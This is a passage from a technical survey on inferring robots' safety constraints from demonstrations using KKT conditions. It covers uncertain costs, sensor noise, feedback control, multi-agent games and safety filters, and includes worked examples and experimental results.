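Suppose the real obstacle is a thin plank that extends from x = 0.5 to x = 1.5 and from y = 0.8 to y = 1. The straight path underneath it, through (1, 0), has a cost of 2. The demonstrator uses a trajectory optimizer that starts with a path high above the plank and gradually lowers its cost. The path stops against the top of the plank at (1, 1), with a cost of 4. This path is a local optimum because no small change that avoids the plank lowers its cost.

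The recording is the same as before, so the global learner again certifies the box (0, 2) × (−1, 1) as unsafe. The box has an area of 4 and the plank only 0.2, so 95% of the certified region is free space. A robot that relied on the certificate would never use the efficient route underneath. The local learner certifies nothing as unsafe here, which is unhelpful but correct.

The mistake can also make the robot unsafe. Suppose the plank is longer, reaching from x = −0.2 to x = 2.2, and as before, only the recorded states have to satisfy the constraint. The global learner still infers that the obstacle covers the whole disc, and the only box that does so without covering the start or the goal ends at x = 0 and x = 2. It therefore certifies both ends of the plank as safe. For the local learner, the true plank is one of the consistent boxes, so it leaves these states undecided.

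The user cannot tell from this result that anything is wrong. When the sides of the obstacle were known, no height could make the detour globally optimal, so the consistent set was empty and the error was visible. With four unknown edges, incorrect values can make the detour globally optimal, so the consistent set is not empty.

The sampling methods have a remedy if the user knows how suboptimal the demonstrator can be. If the demonstration costs at most 1 + δ times as much as the best trajectory, the learner keeps only samples that cost less than

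c(ξ) / (1 + δ).

For the obstacle that fills the strip up to height 1, the detour costs 4 and the best path costs 2.5, so δ = 0.6. The learner keeps only waypoints within 0.5 of (1, 0) and certifies as unsafe the square from x = 0.5 to 1.5 and y = −0.5 to 0.5. This whole square is inside the obstacle. For the plank, δ = 1 and the limit is 2. No waypoint costs less than this limit, so the learner certifies nothing as unsafe.

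It is hard to choose a safe δ for a demonstrator who is only locally optimal, because a local optimum can cost many times as much as the best route. In an experiment with people steering a simulated car, Chou and colleagues assumed a margin of 10%. They treated trajectories with less than 0.9 times the demonstration's cost as certainly unsafe. Above that, the assumed probability of being unsafe fell steadily, to 50% at 0.95 times the cost and zero at the full cost. The resulting probability map had the largest error in any of their experiments.

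Some later methods draw a weaker conclusion from trajectories that outperform the demonstrations. *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (2024) treats a trajectory with a higher reward than the demonstration as only potentially unsafe. It trains a classifier on the states of these trajectories, which are unlabelled, and on the demonstrated states, which are known to be safe. This avoids false certainty, but the classifier's output is a best guess and can't certify that a state is safe or unsafe. Zhang and colleagues also use trajectories that outperform the demonstrations, and generate them near the demonstrations with a learned model of the dynamics.

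### The bartender and the quadrotor

In 2020, Chou and colleagues compared the KKT method with their 2019 sampling method on two larger problems, and the KKT method did better on both. They measured coverage, which is how much of the true safe or unsafe set a learner certifies, and accuracy, which is how much of the certified set is correct.

In the first problem, the robot bartender, a person wearing a virtual reality headset moved a model of the seven-jointed arm through five deliveries while trying to keep total joint movement small. The learner had to find 15 numbers: three edges of the bar top, two of the cabinet, six limits on the tilt and rotation of the hand, and four edges of the region around the customer. No part of the arm was allowed to hit anything, so the constraint applied to 18 points spread over the arm.

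With all five demonstrations, the KKT method certified the true safe and unsafe sets completely and without errors. The theory does not guarantee this result, because the human demonstrations were not exactly locally optimal. The learner therefore minimized the violation of the KKT conditions, and the proof that its certificates are correct no longer applied.

The sampling method learned the limits on the hand's orientation fairly well. Its accuracy sometimes dropped, because the demonstrations were suboptimal and some trajectories with a lower objective value than the demonstrations were in fact safe. It never learned that the bar top and the cabinet were unsafe, and it missed part of the safe set. A large part of the problem was that any of the 18 points could be the one that made a sampled trajectory unsafe, so the program had 18 times as many variables and could handle far fewer samples.

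The second problem involved a simulated quadrotor carrying a delicate load between two buildings. The learner had to find 23 numbers: ten edges of the buildings, six limits on the quadrotor's orientation, six on how fast it could rotate, and one on its control effort. A trajectory optimizer produced the six demonstrations. The KKT method did better overall than the sampling method, even though the sampling method received the exact cost function and the KKT method received only a range, 0.01 to 3, for each of the six weights in the cost.

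For the simpler convex constraints, such as the limits on rotation speed and control effort, the two methods identified the safe sets about equally well. The sampling method had more difficulty with the buildings and with the unsafe sets in general. A quadrotor can't shift its position at one moment without changing its velocity and later positions, so it is hard to find a trajectory that has a lower objective value and differs from the demonstration in just one state. Because so many limits were unknown, a trajectory with a lower objective value might have hit a building, tilted too far or turned too fast. When new samples arrived, the solver could attribute the violation to a different constraint, and the accuracy fluctuated greatly.

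| | Bartender | Quadrotor |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 5, by a person | 6, by an optimizer |
| Unknown numbers in the constraints | 15 | 23 |
| Cost known to the KKT method | exactly | six weights, each from 0.01 to 3 |
| Cost known to the sampling method | exactly | exactly |
| Time for the KKT method to find one θ | 17.2 s | 19.4 s |
| Average time to query one state | 16.4 s | 26.6 s |
| Average time to certify a region | 12.1 s | 43.0 s |

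With the certified safe regions, standard planners found safe trajectories for new starts and goals in both tasks.

These experiments are less demanding than work with a real robot. The model of the arm is kinematic, so each joint moves exactly as far as commanded and forces play no role. The quadrotor has complicated nonlinear dynamics, but it exists only in simulation, and its demonstrations came from solving the kind of problem that the KKT method assumes. Chou and colleagues also specified in advance that every constraint was made of boxes, although the method did determine that one box could not explain the flight paths and that a second was needed.

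## Uncertain costs and imperfect demonstrations

The guarantee for certified states assumes that the learner knows the cost and that the demonstrations are exactly locally optimal. The quadrotor experiment relaxed the first assumption, and the bartender experiment relaxed the second. When the cost is uncertain, the learner certifies fewer states, but its certificates stay correct as long as the true cost is among those it considers. Certificates can be wrong if a demonstration is imperfect.

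### Adding cost weights to the conditions

Suppose the cost is a weighted sum of known terms, Σₖ γₖcₖ(ξ), such as path length and energy use, and the learner has only a range Γ for the weights γ. The cost appears in just one KKT condition, stationarity, which becomes

Σₖ γₖ∇cₖ(ξ) + Σᵢ λᵢ∇gᵢ(ξ) + Σₜ μₜ∇g(pₜ, θ) + Σⱼ νⱼ∇hⱼ(ξ) = 0.

The learner can compute each ∇cₖ from the recording, so the weights enter the KKT conditions linearly, and an inverse problem that was a MILP is still a MILP. This would not work for an unknown exponent in the cost, for example.

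Chou and colleagues then run the same queries as before, with γ as another unknown. To certify a state as safe, the solver has to prove that the state is safe under every θ consistent with the demonstrations for at least one choice of weights in Γ. If Γ contains the true weights, the true θ stays in F and the guarantee still holds, though a wider Γ can only shrink the certified sets.

In the one-waypoint example, let γ multiply the whole cost. The cost gradient at (1, 1) is then (0, 4γ), so stationarity requires μ = 4γ. If γ lies between 0.1 and 5, μ lies between 0.4 and 20. Since μ is always positive, the learner can still infer that θ = 1 without knowing γ exactly. But if the range includes γ = 0, the demonstrator may have had no preference between paths. Then μ can be zero, and every obstacle height up to 1 is consistent with the detour.

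No amount of data can determine the overall scale of the cost weights, because multiplying all weights and multipliers by the same positive number leaves the KKT conditions satisfied. Chou and colleagues prove that, for a known constraint and a cost that is linear in its weights, the conditions confine the weights to a convex cone, meaning that any sum or nonnegative multiple of consistent weight vectors is also consistent. The cone always includes the zero vector, which the user has to exclude, for instance by fixing one weight at 1.

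### Weights that permit the wrong behaviour

Two unknown weights can do more damage than twenty. Chou and colleagues demonstrate this with a simulated point robot whose demonstrations reveal an entire box-shaped obstacle when the learner knows the cost. They tried two sets of uncertain costs:

- Two weights, one on squared horizontal steps and one on squared vertical steps, each between −5 and 5. The learner certified nothing as safe or unsafe.
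- Twenty weights, on horizontal and vertical steps raised to the powers 2, 4, …, 20, each between 0.001 and 5. The learner recovered the safe and unsafe sets completely.

A negative weight rewards long steps. The robot had a maximum step length, and a demonstrator who wanted the longest possible path could have produced the same recordings with no obstacle present.

The one-waypoint example shows how this works. Suppose no step may be longer than √2, which is the length of both steps in the detour through (1, 1). With γ = −1 the cost gradient there is (0, −4), so the demonstrator would like to move the waypoint even higher. The two step limits, x² + y² ≤ 2 and (2 − x)² + y² ≤ 2, prevent that. Their gradients at the waypoint are (2, 2) and (−2, 2), and a multiplier of 1 for each cancels the cost gradient exactly. The learner no longer needs an obstacle to explain the detour. (The range from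 −5 to 5 also includes zero weights, which would have been enough to spoil the result.)

All twenty terms in the larger set penalize movement, so even though the learner can't tell which weights are right, something must have blocked the shorter path under any of them. For a user who is unsure of the cost, the number of weights therefore matters less than whether some combination of them would favor the demonstrated detours even if nothing blocked the shorter path.

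### A preference that looks like an obstacle

Positive weights can cause the same problem. Suppose the demonstrator may value height, as a drone operator might for the view, so the cost is c(x, y) − wy with w ≥ 0. At (1, 1) the cost gradient is (0, 4 − w), and stationarity requires μ = 4 − w. If w can be at most 3, μ is at least 1 and the learner still finds θ = 1. If w can be 4, μ can be zero, and the detour is no longer evidence of an obstacle.

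The critical value of w equals the multiplier in the original solution because stationarity involves only the sum of the gradients. A tight linear constraint contributes a constant vector to that sum, here 4 · (0, −1). The linear cost term −4y contributes the same vector, so the two are interchangeable at a single solution.

The two explanations stop being interchangeable when the task changes. Here the start and goal are at (0, s) and (2, s), and the demonstrator either passes over an obstacle of height 1 or faces no obstacle and values height with w = 4.

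| Height s of start and goal | Waypoint with the obstacle | Waypoint with the preference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| 3 | (1, 3) | (1, 4) |
| −1 | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |

The preference lifts the waypoint by 1 in every task, while the obstacle lifts it only when the straight path is too low. If the learner mistakes a real obstacle for a preference, its planned path in the last row hits the obstacle.

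The second row shows that a straight path can be useful when the cost is uncertain. The path through (1, 3) revealed little about the obstacle on its own, but here it determines w. The detour shows that the obstacle is no higher than 1 and so does not touch the waypoint at height 3, where stationarity then gives w = 0. With w = 0, the detour's KKT conditions give μ = 4 and θ = 1. This assumes that w is the same in both tasks.

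*Inverse Linear Quadratic Gaussian Games* (Ren and Kamgarpour, 2026) applies the same equivalence to several agents, such as cars, with linear dynamics, Gaussian noise and quadratic costs. When the agents share linear constraints, their equilibrium is also an equilibrium of an unconstrained game in which each agent has an extra linear cost. The method first recovers this combined linear cost from the agents' control policies, then calculates the multipliers and subtracts the constraint's share. The remaining cost shows, for instance, whether a car turned sharply because its intended route did or because another car was in the way. In 100 simulated three-agent games with random costs, the recovered costs and multipliers closely reproduced the original behaviour.

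Ren and Kamgarpour can do the subtraction because they know the constraints. Even so, several combinations of costs and multipliers may fit, and their algorithm selects one. A learner that doesn't know the constraint needs another source of information, such as a second task or a limit on the weights.

Ren and Kamgarpour also study the effect of applying a learned cost to a system with slightly different dynamics. They prove that the loss in performance grows at most linearly with the errors in the cost and the dynamics, but the constant in this bound grows exponentially with the square of the time horizon, so the bound is of little use for long tasks. In simulations of three cars at an intersection, the median loss grew linearly for errors up to 0.075 and faster beyond that. At 0.1, the cars no longer followed the original crossing paths. The bound and simulations cover only games without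 hard constraints. With constraints, several sets of multipliers can fit the same behaviour, and Ren and Kamgarpour could not bound how errors affect the multipliers.

Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study building the constraint into the reward instead of separating it from the cost. This simplifies the learning problem, but they find a trade-off with how well the result generalizes, as expected from the table. The algorithm in *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* keeps the reward and constraint separate without needing a predefined task reward.

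### Minimizing the residuals

A person's demonstration almost never satisfies the KKT conditions exactly, and the exact inverse problem then often has no solution. Chou and colleagues replace it with a problem that always looks for the best fit:

minimize Σⱼ (‖statʲ‖₁ + ‖compʲ‖₁)

subject to

- g(p, θ) ≤ 0 for every recorded state p
- all inequality multipliers ≥ 0

Here statʲ is the stationarity residual of demonstration j, compʲ lists its complementary slackness products, such as μₜ g(pₜ, θ), and ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values. Menner et al. and Zhang et al. instead minimize the squared stationarity residual and require complementary slackness to hold exactly.

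To see which errors show up in the residuals, suppose the obstacle's true height is 1 and the best waypoint is (1, 1), but the recorded waypoint differs slightly.

| Recorded waypoint | Cost gradient | Estimated θ | Total residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (0, 4) | 1 | 0 |
| (1.1, 1) | (0.4, 4) | 1 | 0.4 |
| (1, 1.1) | (0, 4.4) | 1.1 | 0 |
| (1, 0.9) | (0, 3.6) | 0.9 | 0 |

The sideways slip to (1.1, 1) leaves a residual of 0.4, because the top of the obstacle can only push upwards and nothing cancels the horizontal part of the gradient. The error shows up in the residual but does not harm the estimate.

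The cautious waypoint at (1, 1.1) leaves no residual, because an obstacle of height 1.1 would explain it perfectly. The learner therefore certifies the strip between heights 1 and 1.1 as unsafe, although it is free. A waypoint recorded at (1, 0.9), perhaps because a sensor was off, is worse, because the learner then certifies the strip between 0.9 and 1 as safe when it is inside the obstacle.

A more flexible constraint formula can hide even the sideways slip. If the top is allowed to slope, a slope of −0.1 fits the waypoint (1.1, 1) with zero residual, but the estimated top is then too high on the left and too low on the right.

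Uncertain weights can also hide errors. Scaling down the cost scales down the residual, so if γ can vary between 0.1 and 5, the solver will set it to 0.1 and report a residual of 0.04 for the slip instead of 0.4. Residuals are comparable only after the user has fixed the scale of the weights.

Additional demonstrations can correct an estimate of the obstacle's height that is too high, but not one that is too low. Given one recording at (1, 1) and one at (1, 1.1), the relaxed problem returns θ = 1 with a residual of 0.44, because it still forbids an obstacle that covers the lower waypoint. For the same reason, a single recording at (1, 0.9) lowers the estimate to 0.9 even alongside ten accurate ones, and the only warning is a total residual of 4.

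Solving the relaxed problem gives a single best-fitting θ, but a certificate requires the whole set of possible values. One option is to accept every θ whose residual stays below a tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.44, the cautious waypoint at (1, 1.1) is consistent with every height from 1 to 1.1, so the learner correctly leaves the disputed strip undecided. With a tolerance of 0.2, the learner would still reject the true height.

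### Why extra cost does not determine the tolerance

The sampling methods can directly use a margin for how suboptimal the demonstrator is. Deriving the KKT method's tolerance from that margin is harder because, as Chou and colleagues point out, the relationship between extra cost and KKT violation is generally unknown.

The example shows how loosely the residual tracks suboptimality. The slip to (1.1, 1) raises the cost by only 0.02, from 4 to 4.02, and leaves a residual of 0.4. The cautious waypoint raises the cost by 0.42 but leaves no residual. The accurate detour also leaves no residual, although it costs 60% more than the best path around the side.

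Even for small slips along the boundary, the relationship depends on how sharply the cost curves. If a waypoint is off by d in a direction in which the cost has curvature k, then

extra cost = kd²/2 and residual = kd = √(2k · extra cost).

Here k = 4, and an extra cost of 0.02 corresponds to a residual of 0.4. With k = 400, the same extra cost would correspond to a residual of 4. So a residual tolerance that suits one cost function or one part of a trajectory may be far too strict or too lax for another.

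Chou and colleagues report that the certified sets tend to be conservative in practice despite the missing guarantee, but their only evidence is the bartender task.

### Noisy measurements

Even if a demonstrator acts perfectly, the sensors may record the motion inaccurately. This is a serious problem for the stationarity condition, which depends on differences between neighbouring positions. In the bead picture, the pull on a bead is 2(xₜ₋₁ + xₜ₊₁ − 2xₜ). If each position has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1 cm, the error in the pull has a standard deviation of about 4.9 cm. On a curve with a radius of 1 m and steps of 5 cm, the true pull is only 0.5 cm. Recording positions more densely makes the relative error larger, because halving the step length divides the true pull by four and leaves the error unchanged. Smoothing the recording helps, but it can also round off the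 bends that reveal the constraint.

Collecting more recordings doesn't necessarily remove the error either. Take a demonstrator with no obstacle, the cost γc(x, y) − 4y and a true γ of 1, whose best waypoint is (1, 1). The vertical part of stationarity is 4γy = 4. If the sensor reports heights of 0.5 and 1.5 equally often, the least-squares estimate is

γ = Σy / Σy² = 2 / 2.5 = 0.8,

and it stays at 0.8 however often the demonstrator repeats the path. The noise is in the quantity that multiplies the unknown weight, so its square appears in the denominator and does not average out.

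Statisticians call this an errors-in-variables problem. In *Inverse Optimal Control as an Errors-in-Variables Problem*, Rickenbach, Scampicchio and Zeilinger (2023) estimate the true trajectory together with the cost weights. They treat all recordings as noisy copies of one optimal trajectory. If the type of noise distribution is known, such as Gaussian, they look for the most probable combination of trajectory and weights. If it is unknown, they look for the trajectory closest to the recordings among those that satisfy the KKT conditions exactly. In the example, that trajectory passes through (1, 1), the average of the recordings, and the estimate of γ is 1.

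Rickenbach and colleagues prove that, for linear dynamics, flat-faced constraints and quadratic costs, the estimates converge to the true weights as the number of recordings grows, if the noise averages to zero and the solver finds the global optimum. In simulations of a simple car with 5% noise, the error in the weights was 0.29 with their method, compared with 3.20 with ordinary least squares. With nonlinear dynamics, however, the solver may stop at a local optimum, and it needed very careful tuning for a model of blood glucose.

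Noise also causes problems for complementary slackness. In *Inverse Optimal Control with Constraint Relaxation*, Rickenbach, Lahr and Zeilinger (2025) observe that a noisy recording has zero probability of lying exactly on a known limit. Enforcing complementary slackness exactly then sets every multiplier to zero, as if the limit did not exist. A simple fix is to treat violations of the limit as contact, but this does not help with recordings that fall just short of it.

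Rickenbach, Lahr and Zeilinger instead turn the limit into a penalty on violations. The slope of this penalty normally jumps at the boundary. Averaging over the noise smooths the jump, so the penalty already has part of its full slope at a recording just inside the limit. The amount of noise determines the width of the transition. They compared the three approaches using ten demonstrations with 5% noise. The table gives the average error in the cost weights, whose true values lay between 3 and 10.

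| System | Exact slackness | Violations count as contact | Smoothed penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass on a spring | 4.34 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Pendulum | 8.60 | 8.50 | 0.86 |
| Simple car | 372.84 | 3.19 | 0.25 |

The earlier paper *Maximum Likelihood Methods for Inverse Learning of Optimal Controllers* (Menner and Zeilinger, 2020) combined the KKT conditions with maximum likelihood estimation and used a branch-and-bound search to handle the constraints under noise.

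All three papers learn an unknown cost under known constraints. Noise has a different effect when the constraint is unknown, because the learner can move the boundary to fit the recording. A single noisy contact then shifts θ, as at (1, 0.9). If a path slides along a flat top, the inferred boundary can't be higher than the lowest recorded state, so the other states appear to lie above it. Estimating the trajectory jointly with θ should help here too, since recordings at heights 0.9, 1 and 1.1 would average to the correct height. It would not help with a demonstrator who always stays 0.1 away from the boundary, because that error doesn't average to zero. Disturbances that push the robot itself off course need separate treatment, because a demonstrator with feedback reacts to them.

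### Checks on real data

The residual is the easiest thing to check, and it is best compared with the cost gradient at each time step. A residual of 0.4 where the gradient is about 4 is a 10% mismatch. Zhang and colleagues provide some evidence that this comparison is informative. They used one demonstration per task to locate a boundary at −3. Their estimate was −2.98 for a simulated running robot and −2.05 for a four-legged one, whose demonstration had larger KKT residuals. But the residual can also be small when the demonstrator was too cautious or a sensor was shifted.

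Fitting θ to some of the demonstrations and testing it on held-out ones can reveal some of these errors. If the learner has inferred a height of 1.1 from a cautious detour and a held-out path passes safely through (1, 1.05), the certificate for that state is wrong. Held-out paths from the same demonstrator may share the same habits, so it is better to include another person or ask for a few deliberately tight passes. The held-out tasks should also have different starts and goals, because this variation distinguishes a preference from an obstacle.

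Finally, the user can repeat the queries under other assumptions and keep only the certificates that hold in every case. For the cost, the user can widen the range of weights and add terms that the demonstrator might plausibly care about. For caution, the learner can treat the demonstrator's margin as another unknown. If the margin can be anything from 0 to 0.2, the waypoint at (1, 1.1) implies a height between 0.9 and 1.1, which includes the true value. A possible sensor error of 0.1 in either direction widens this range to between 0.8 and 1.2. For flat faces with known directions, both allowances only shift offsets, so the problem remains a MILP. The learner then certifies less, but a planner can rely on the remaining certificates as long as the real margins and errors stay within the assumed ranges.

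## Demonstrators that use feedback, play against others or run a safety filter

The KKT conditions describe the solutions of a particular optimization problem, so the learner has to start from the problem the demonstrator solved. So far, that problem has been to plan a single trajectory, with no disturbances or other agents, and follow it exactly. Many robots work differently. A drone in the wind keeps correcting its course. A delivery robot in a corridor makes way for others that are also making way for it. Some robots follow a plan that ignores obstacles, and a separate safety program overrides the plan when necessary.

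Robots that use feedback, play against others or run a safety filter still solve optimization problems with their own KKT conditions. Zhang and colleagues list methods for all three cases in their paper on unknown dynamics.

A learner that inverts the wrong problem can make an error that doesn't show up in the residual. Suppose a drone flies over the obstacle of height 1 from the constructed example. Gusts can push the drone up or down by up to 0.3, and its controller cancels two thirds of each push, so it can miss the planned waypoint by up to 0.1. The drone therefore plans to pass through (1, 1.1). On a calm day the recording shows exactly that waypoint, and a learner that ignores the gusts infers a height of 1.1, the same mistake as with the cautious demonstrator.

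The drone planned its path under the constraint θ + 0.1 − y ≤ 0. This constraint must be tight at (1, 1.1), which gives the correct height, θ = 1. But the learner can only write down this constraint if it knows how well the controller rejects gusts. If the controller didn't reject them at all, the same planned waypoint would imply a height of 0.8.

### Planning for the worst case

Chiu and colleagues solve this problem for demonstrators with linear dynamics,

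xₜ₊₁ = Aₜxₜ + Bₜuₜ + wₜ and yₜ = Cₜxₜ + eₜ.

Here wₜ is a disturbance such as a gust, yₜ is what the sensors report, and eₜ is the sensor error. The demonstrator and the learner both know bounds on wₜ and eₜ. Before setting off, the demonstrator plans a nominal path, which consists of the states zₜ and controls vₜ it would follow without any noise. It also chooses a feedback law that responds to deviations from this path:

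uₜ = vₜ + Σ Kₜ,ₛ(yₛ − Cₛzₛ), summed over all times s up to t.

The demonstrator minimizes the cost of the nominal path while ensuring that no noise within the bounds can make the robot violate a constraint.

It is awkward to optimize the gains K directly. A gust changes the robot's position, the controller reacts, and its reaction changes later positions, to which the controller reacts again. The final deviation is therefore a complicated function of K. A technique called system-level synthesis avoids this by optimizing the matrix Φ that maps all the noise to all the resulting deviations:

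(x − z, u − v) = Φ(w, e).

If a matrix Φ satisfies a set of linear equations and has the right pattern of zeros, it corresponds to a feedback law K that uses only past and present measurements, and the demonstrator can calculate K from Φ.

For a constraint g, the requirement on the plan becomes

max g((z, v) + Φ(w, e), θ) ≤ 0,

where the maximum is over all noise within the bounds. If the constraint is a single flat face and each component of the noise is at most r, the maximum just adds a margin to the face. The margin is r times the sum of the absolute values of the entries of Φ that affect the distance to the face. In the drone example there is one such entry, ⅓, and r is 0.3, so the margin is 0.1.

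The KKT conditions keep their form, but the stationarity condition now contains gradients with respect to z, v and Φ. The learner evaluates all the conditions at the plan instead of at a recorded run. When a demonstrator designs the feedback law first and then plans a path around it, the learner adds equations that fix Φ.

### Recovering the plan from noisy runs

The learner never sees the plan. It has D runs of the same plan with the same feedback law, each with different noise, and it works backwards in three steps:

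1. Subtract each run from the next. The plan cancels, which leaves u⁽ᵈ⁾ − u⁽ᵈ⁻¹⁾ = K(y⁽ᵈ⁾ − y⁽ᵈ⁻¹⁾), and least squares gives K.
2. Insert K into the feedback law, which then says that u − Ky equals v − KCz in every run. Together with the noise-free dynamics, this is a linear system with exactly one solution for z and v.
3. Calculate Φ from K, and solve the KKT conditions of the worst-case problem for θ.

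Suppose a controller measures a drone's height y and sets its vertical thrust u. In one run y is 1.02 and u is 0.45, and in another y is 1.08 and u is 0.33. The height is 0.06 higher in the second run and the thrust is 0.12 lower, so the gain is −2. In both runs, u + 2y = 2.49. This sum equals the planned thrust plus twice the planned height, and the dynamics determine how much each contributes.

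With nₒ sensor outputs at each of the times 0 to T, the matrix K has nₒ(T + 1) columns, and the learner needs at least that many differences between runs. The condition is therefore

D ≥ nₒ(T + 1) + 1.

A robot that reports two position coordinates over T = 20 steps needs 43 runs, and a quadcopter that reports all 12 numbers in its state needs 253. The runs also have to differ in every output. If the robot always started from the same state and had perfect sensors, its first measurement would never vary, and the learner couldn't determine how the controller responds to it.

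All these runs still count as one demonstration in the earlier sense, because they share one nominal path. To learn about parts of the constraint that this path doesn't press against, the learner needs runs of other plans and must be able to match each run to its plan.

Chiu and colleagues prove that the first two steps recover the exact feedback law and nominal path if the dynamics are linear and the learner observes the runs without error. The true θ then satisfies the KKT conditions, so the certificates are conservative by the usual proof. Here the certificates apply to a plan together with its feedback law, because a path that is safe with a good controller may be unsafe with a poor one.

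The noise bounds also have to be right. If the learner in the drone example used a gust bound of 0.6, it would assume a margin of 0.2, infer a height of 0.9 and certify part of the obstacle as safe.

### Errors in the recordings

The sensor error eₜ does no harm in the first step, because the controller reacts to the same wrong measurement that the learner receives. Errors that arise later, while the data travel to the learner, do affect the result. If these transmission errors are smaller than ε in each run, Chiu and colleagues bound the error in the estimated feedback law K̃ by

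‖K̃ − K‖ ≤ √(D − 1) · ‖Y†‖ · (‖K̃‖ + 1) · ε.

Y is the matrix of true output differences and Y† is its pseudoinverse, whose norm is large if the runs hardly differ in some direction. Halving the transmission error halves the bound. Stronger gusts also lower it, because they make the runs differ more. Additional runs help much less, since √(D − 1) usually grows about as fast as ‖Y†‖ shrinks.

A similar linear bound holds for the nominal path. Neither bound covers θ. The only evidence for θ is a simulation of a double integrator (a robot whose controls set its acceleration), in which the average error in θ stayed small when the transmission errors were small.

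Nonlinear dynamics weaken the guarantees. The learner can still find the feedback law by least squares, because the controller is linear in the measurements. But the learner must fit the nominal path by nonlinear regression, and Chiu and colleagues can't guarantee that this finds the right path. The worst-case constraint must also include a margin for the error from linearizing the dynamics.

They tested the method in simulation with 100 runs per experiment. The systems were a double integrator, a unicycle (a ground robot that steers and changes speed), a nonlinear quadcopter with six state variables and a linearized one with 12. Some demonstrators used system-level synthesis. Others used a standard controller designed before the path, based on either control contraction metrics or proportional-derivative control. In one experiment the controller saw only noisy positions. The method accurately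 recovered the plan, the feedback law and the obstacle in every case. The noise-free method of Chou and colleagues put the boundaries in the wrong place when applied to double-integrator runs.

Collecting many runs could partly protect a noise-free learner, because the obstacle can't be higher than the lowest run above it. But the worst case usually requires many gusts in a row to push in the same harmful direction. This almost never happens, so even the lowest run tends to stay well above the obstacle.

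These experiments show that the method works when the demonstrator solves exactly the problem that the learner inverts. That assumption is plausible for a robot with a known type of controller. A person steering a drone also leaves a margin for gusts, but that margin is unlikely to equal the worst case of a linear feedback law.

### Several agents

When several robots share a space, each one's best path depends on where the others go. Zhang and colleagues assume that every demonstration is a local Nash equilibrium, meaning that no robot can lower its own cost by making a small change to only its own trajectory while respecting its constraints. From these demonstrations, they learn constraints that link the robots, such as the distance they keep from one another.

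Each agent i then solves its own version of the demonstrator's problem while the other trajectories stay fixed. Its stationarity condition contains the gradient of its own cost Jⁱ with respect to its own trajectory ξⁱ:

∇Jⁱ(ξ) + Σ λⁱ∇gⁱ(ξ) + Σ μⁱ∇gⁱ(ξ, θ) + Σ νⁱ∇hⁱ(ξ) = 0.

The learner stacks these conditions for all agents, each with its own multipliers, and looks for one θ that satisfies them together. *Inferring Objectives in Continuous Dynamic Games from Noise-Corrupted Partial State Observations* (Peters and colleagues, 2021) had already combined agents' KKT conditions this way, but to infer their costs.

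A small example shows why the multipliers must be separate. Robot 1 goes from (0, 0) to (2, 0) and robot 2 goes the opposite way. Each has one free waypoint, reached at the same moment, and the same cost as in the earlier example. The robots must stay at least θ apart, and the true θ is 1. Suppose robot 1 passes through (1, 0.8) and robot 2 through (1, −0.2). The cost pulls robot 1 back towards the straight line with strength 4 × 0.8 = 3.2 and robot 2 with strength 4 × 0.2 = 0.8. Balancing these pulls takes a multiplier of 3.2 for robot 1 and 0.8 for robot 2. Both are positive, so the constraint is tight and θ = 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.

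The split could also have been 0.5 and 0.5, or 0.3 and 0.7. In all these cases neither robot can move closer to its straight line unless the other makes room. *Learning Dynamic Games for Cooperative Iterative Tasks* (2026) describes this as a general feature of dynamic games, which can have several equilibria that favour different players. Having several equilibria makes planning harder because the robots have to agree on one, but the learner only has to explain the one in the recording.

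Now suppose the learner treats the two robots as a single system that minimizes their total cost. Only an even split is optimal for this system. It has one distance constraint with one multiplier, which would have to equal both 3.2 and 0.8. The best compromise leaves a residual of 2.4, so the learner would wrongly conclude that the demonstration was poor.

Another mistake is to study one robot and treat the others as moving obstacles with no constraints of their own. In the example, this would leave robot 1's departure from its straight line unexplained. Zhang and colleagues applied the single-agent method of Chou and colleagues in this way to three simulated quadcopters, treating the first and third as obstacles. The method failed to recover the second quadcopter's constraint and left a stationarity error of 1.8. Solving the stacked conditions recovered all the constraint parameters exactly.

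### What interactions can and cannot reveal

The true θ satisfies the stacked conditions, so the certificates are again conservative. But some constraints stay hidden no matter how many interactions the learner records. Zhang and colleagues give the example of one agent that must stay at least 1 metre from another, while the second must stay at least 2 metres from the first. The two are never less than 2 metres apart, so the 1-metre limit is never tight, and a limit of 1.5 metres would produce the same behaviour. This doesn't matter as long as the same two agents meet, but if the first agent met a third one that had no such limit, the learner could not tell how close the first was allowed to come.

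Most of these constraints depend on the relative positions of two agents, so the learner can use the same MILP as before, with the difference between their positions in place of a single position. Each agent has to check every other agent at every time step, so the number of binary variables grows roughly with the square of the number of agents. For circular keep-out zones, the solver needed 0.03 seconds with two agents and 6.24 seconds with 100. Box-shaped zones took 0.06 seconds with two agents and 5.37 seconds with ten. A tilted four-sided zone took 54.86 seconds with two agents.

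In simulation, Zhang and colleagues also recovered a maximum distance between agents, a keep-out distance that increases when another agent approaches, and a line-of-sight rule. This rule requires a robot to keep another one inside a cone around its own direction of travel, and θ sets the cone's width. They repeated some of the tests with two real ground robots, whose demonstrations were not exact equilibria. The learner recovered a box-shaped constraint less accurately from these demonstrations, but plans based on certified volumes were still safe.

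They also compared their method with that of Peters and colleagues, which treats collision avoidance as part of the cost by adding a penalty of −w log(distance²) and learning the weight w. Across 100 demonstrations with different starts and goals, 36% of the plans from the cost method violated the true distance limit, while none from the constraint method did. The constraint method took 99 milliseconds on average and the cost method 69.

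In the example of the two robots, a weight of w = 1 explains their behaviour perfectly if each moves aside by 0.5. But in a new task where every step costs twice as much, the same penalty no longer keeps them 1 apart. The two forces balance when each robot has moved aside by about 0.35, which leaves a distance of 0.71.

In this kind of equilibrium, each agent treats the others' trajectories as fixed and doesn't expect them to react. This assumption can fail when the demonstrators are people. A driver who edges into a junction to make another car yield expects a reaction, and so is solving a different problem. The equilibrium model also omits noise and feedback. Ren and Kamgarpour include both, but only for linear-quadratic games whose constraints the learner already knows.

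### Safety filters

Many robots leave obstacles out of their plans. A planner proposes a control, and a safety filter changes it as little as possible to keep the robot safe. *Inverse Safety Filtering* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses these changes to infer what the filter makes the robot avoid.

They write the safety constraint as h(s, θ) ≥ 0, where s is the constraint state, so h has the opposite sign to g. For a round obstacle with centre θ and known radius r, h is ‖s − θ‖² − r². At each time step the filter solves

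minimize ½‖u − u_nom‖²

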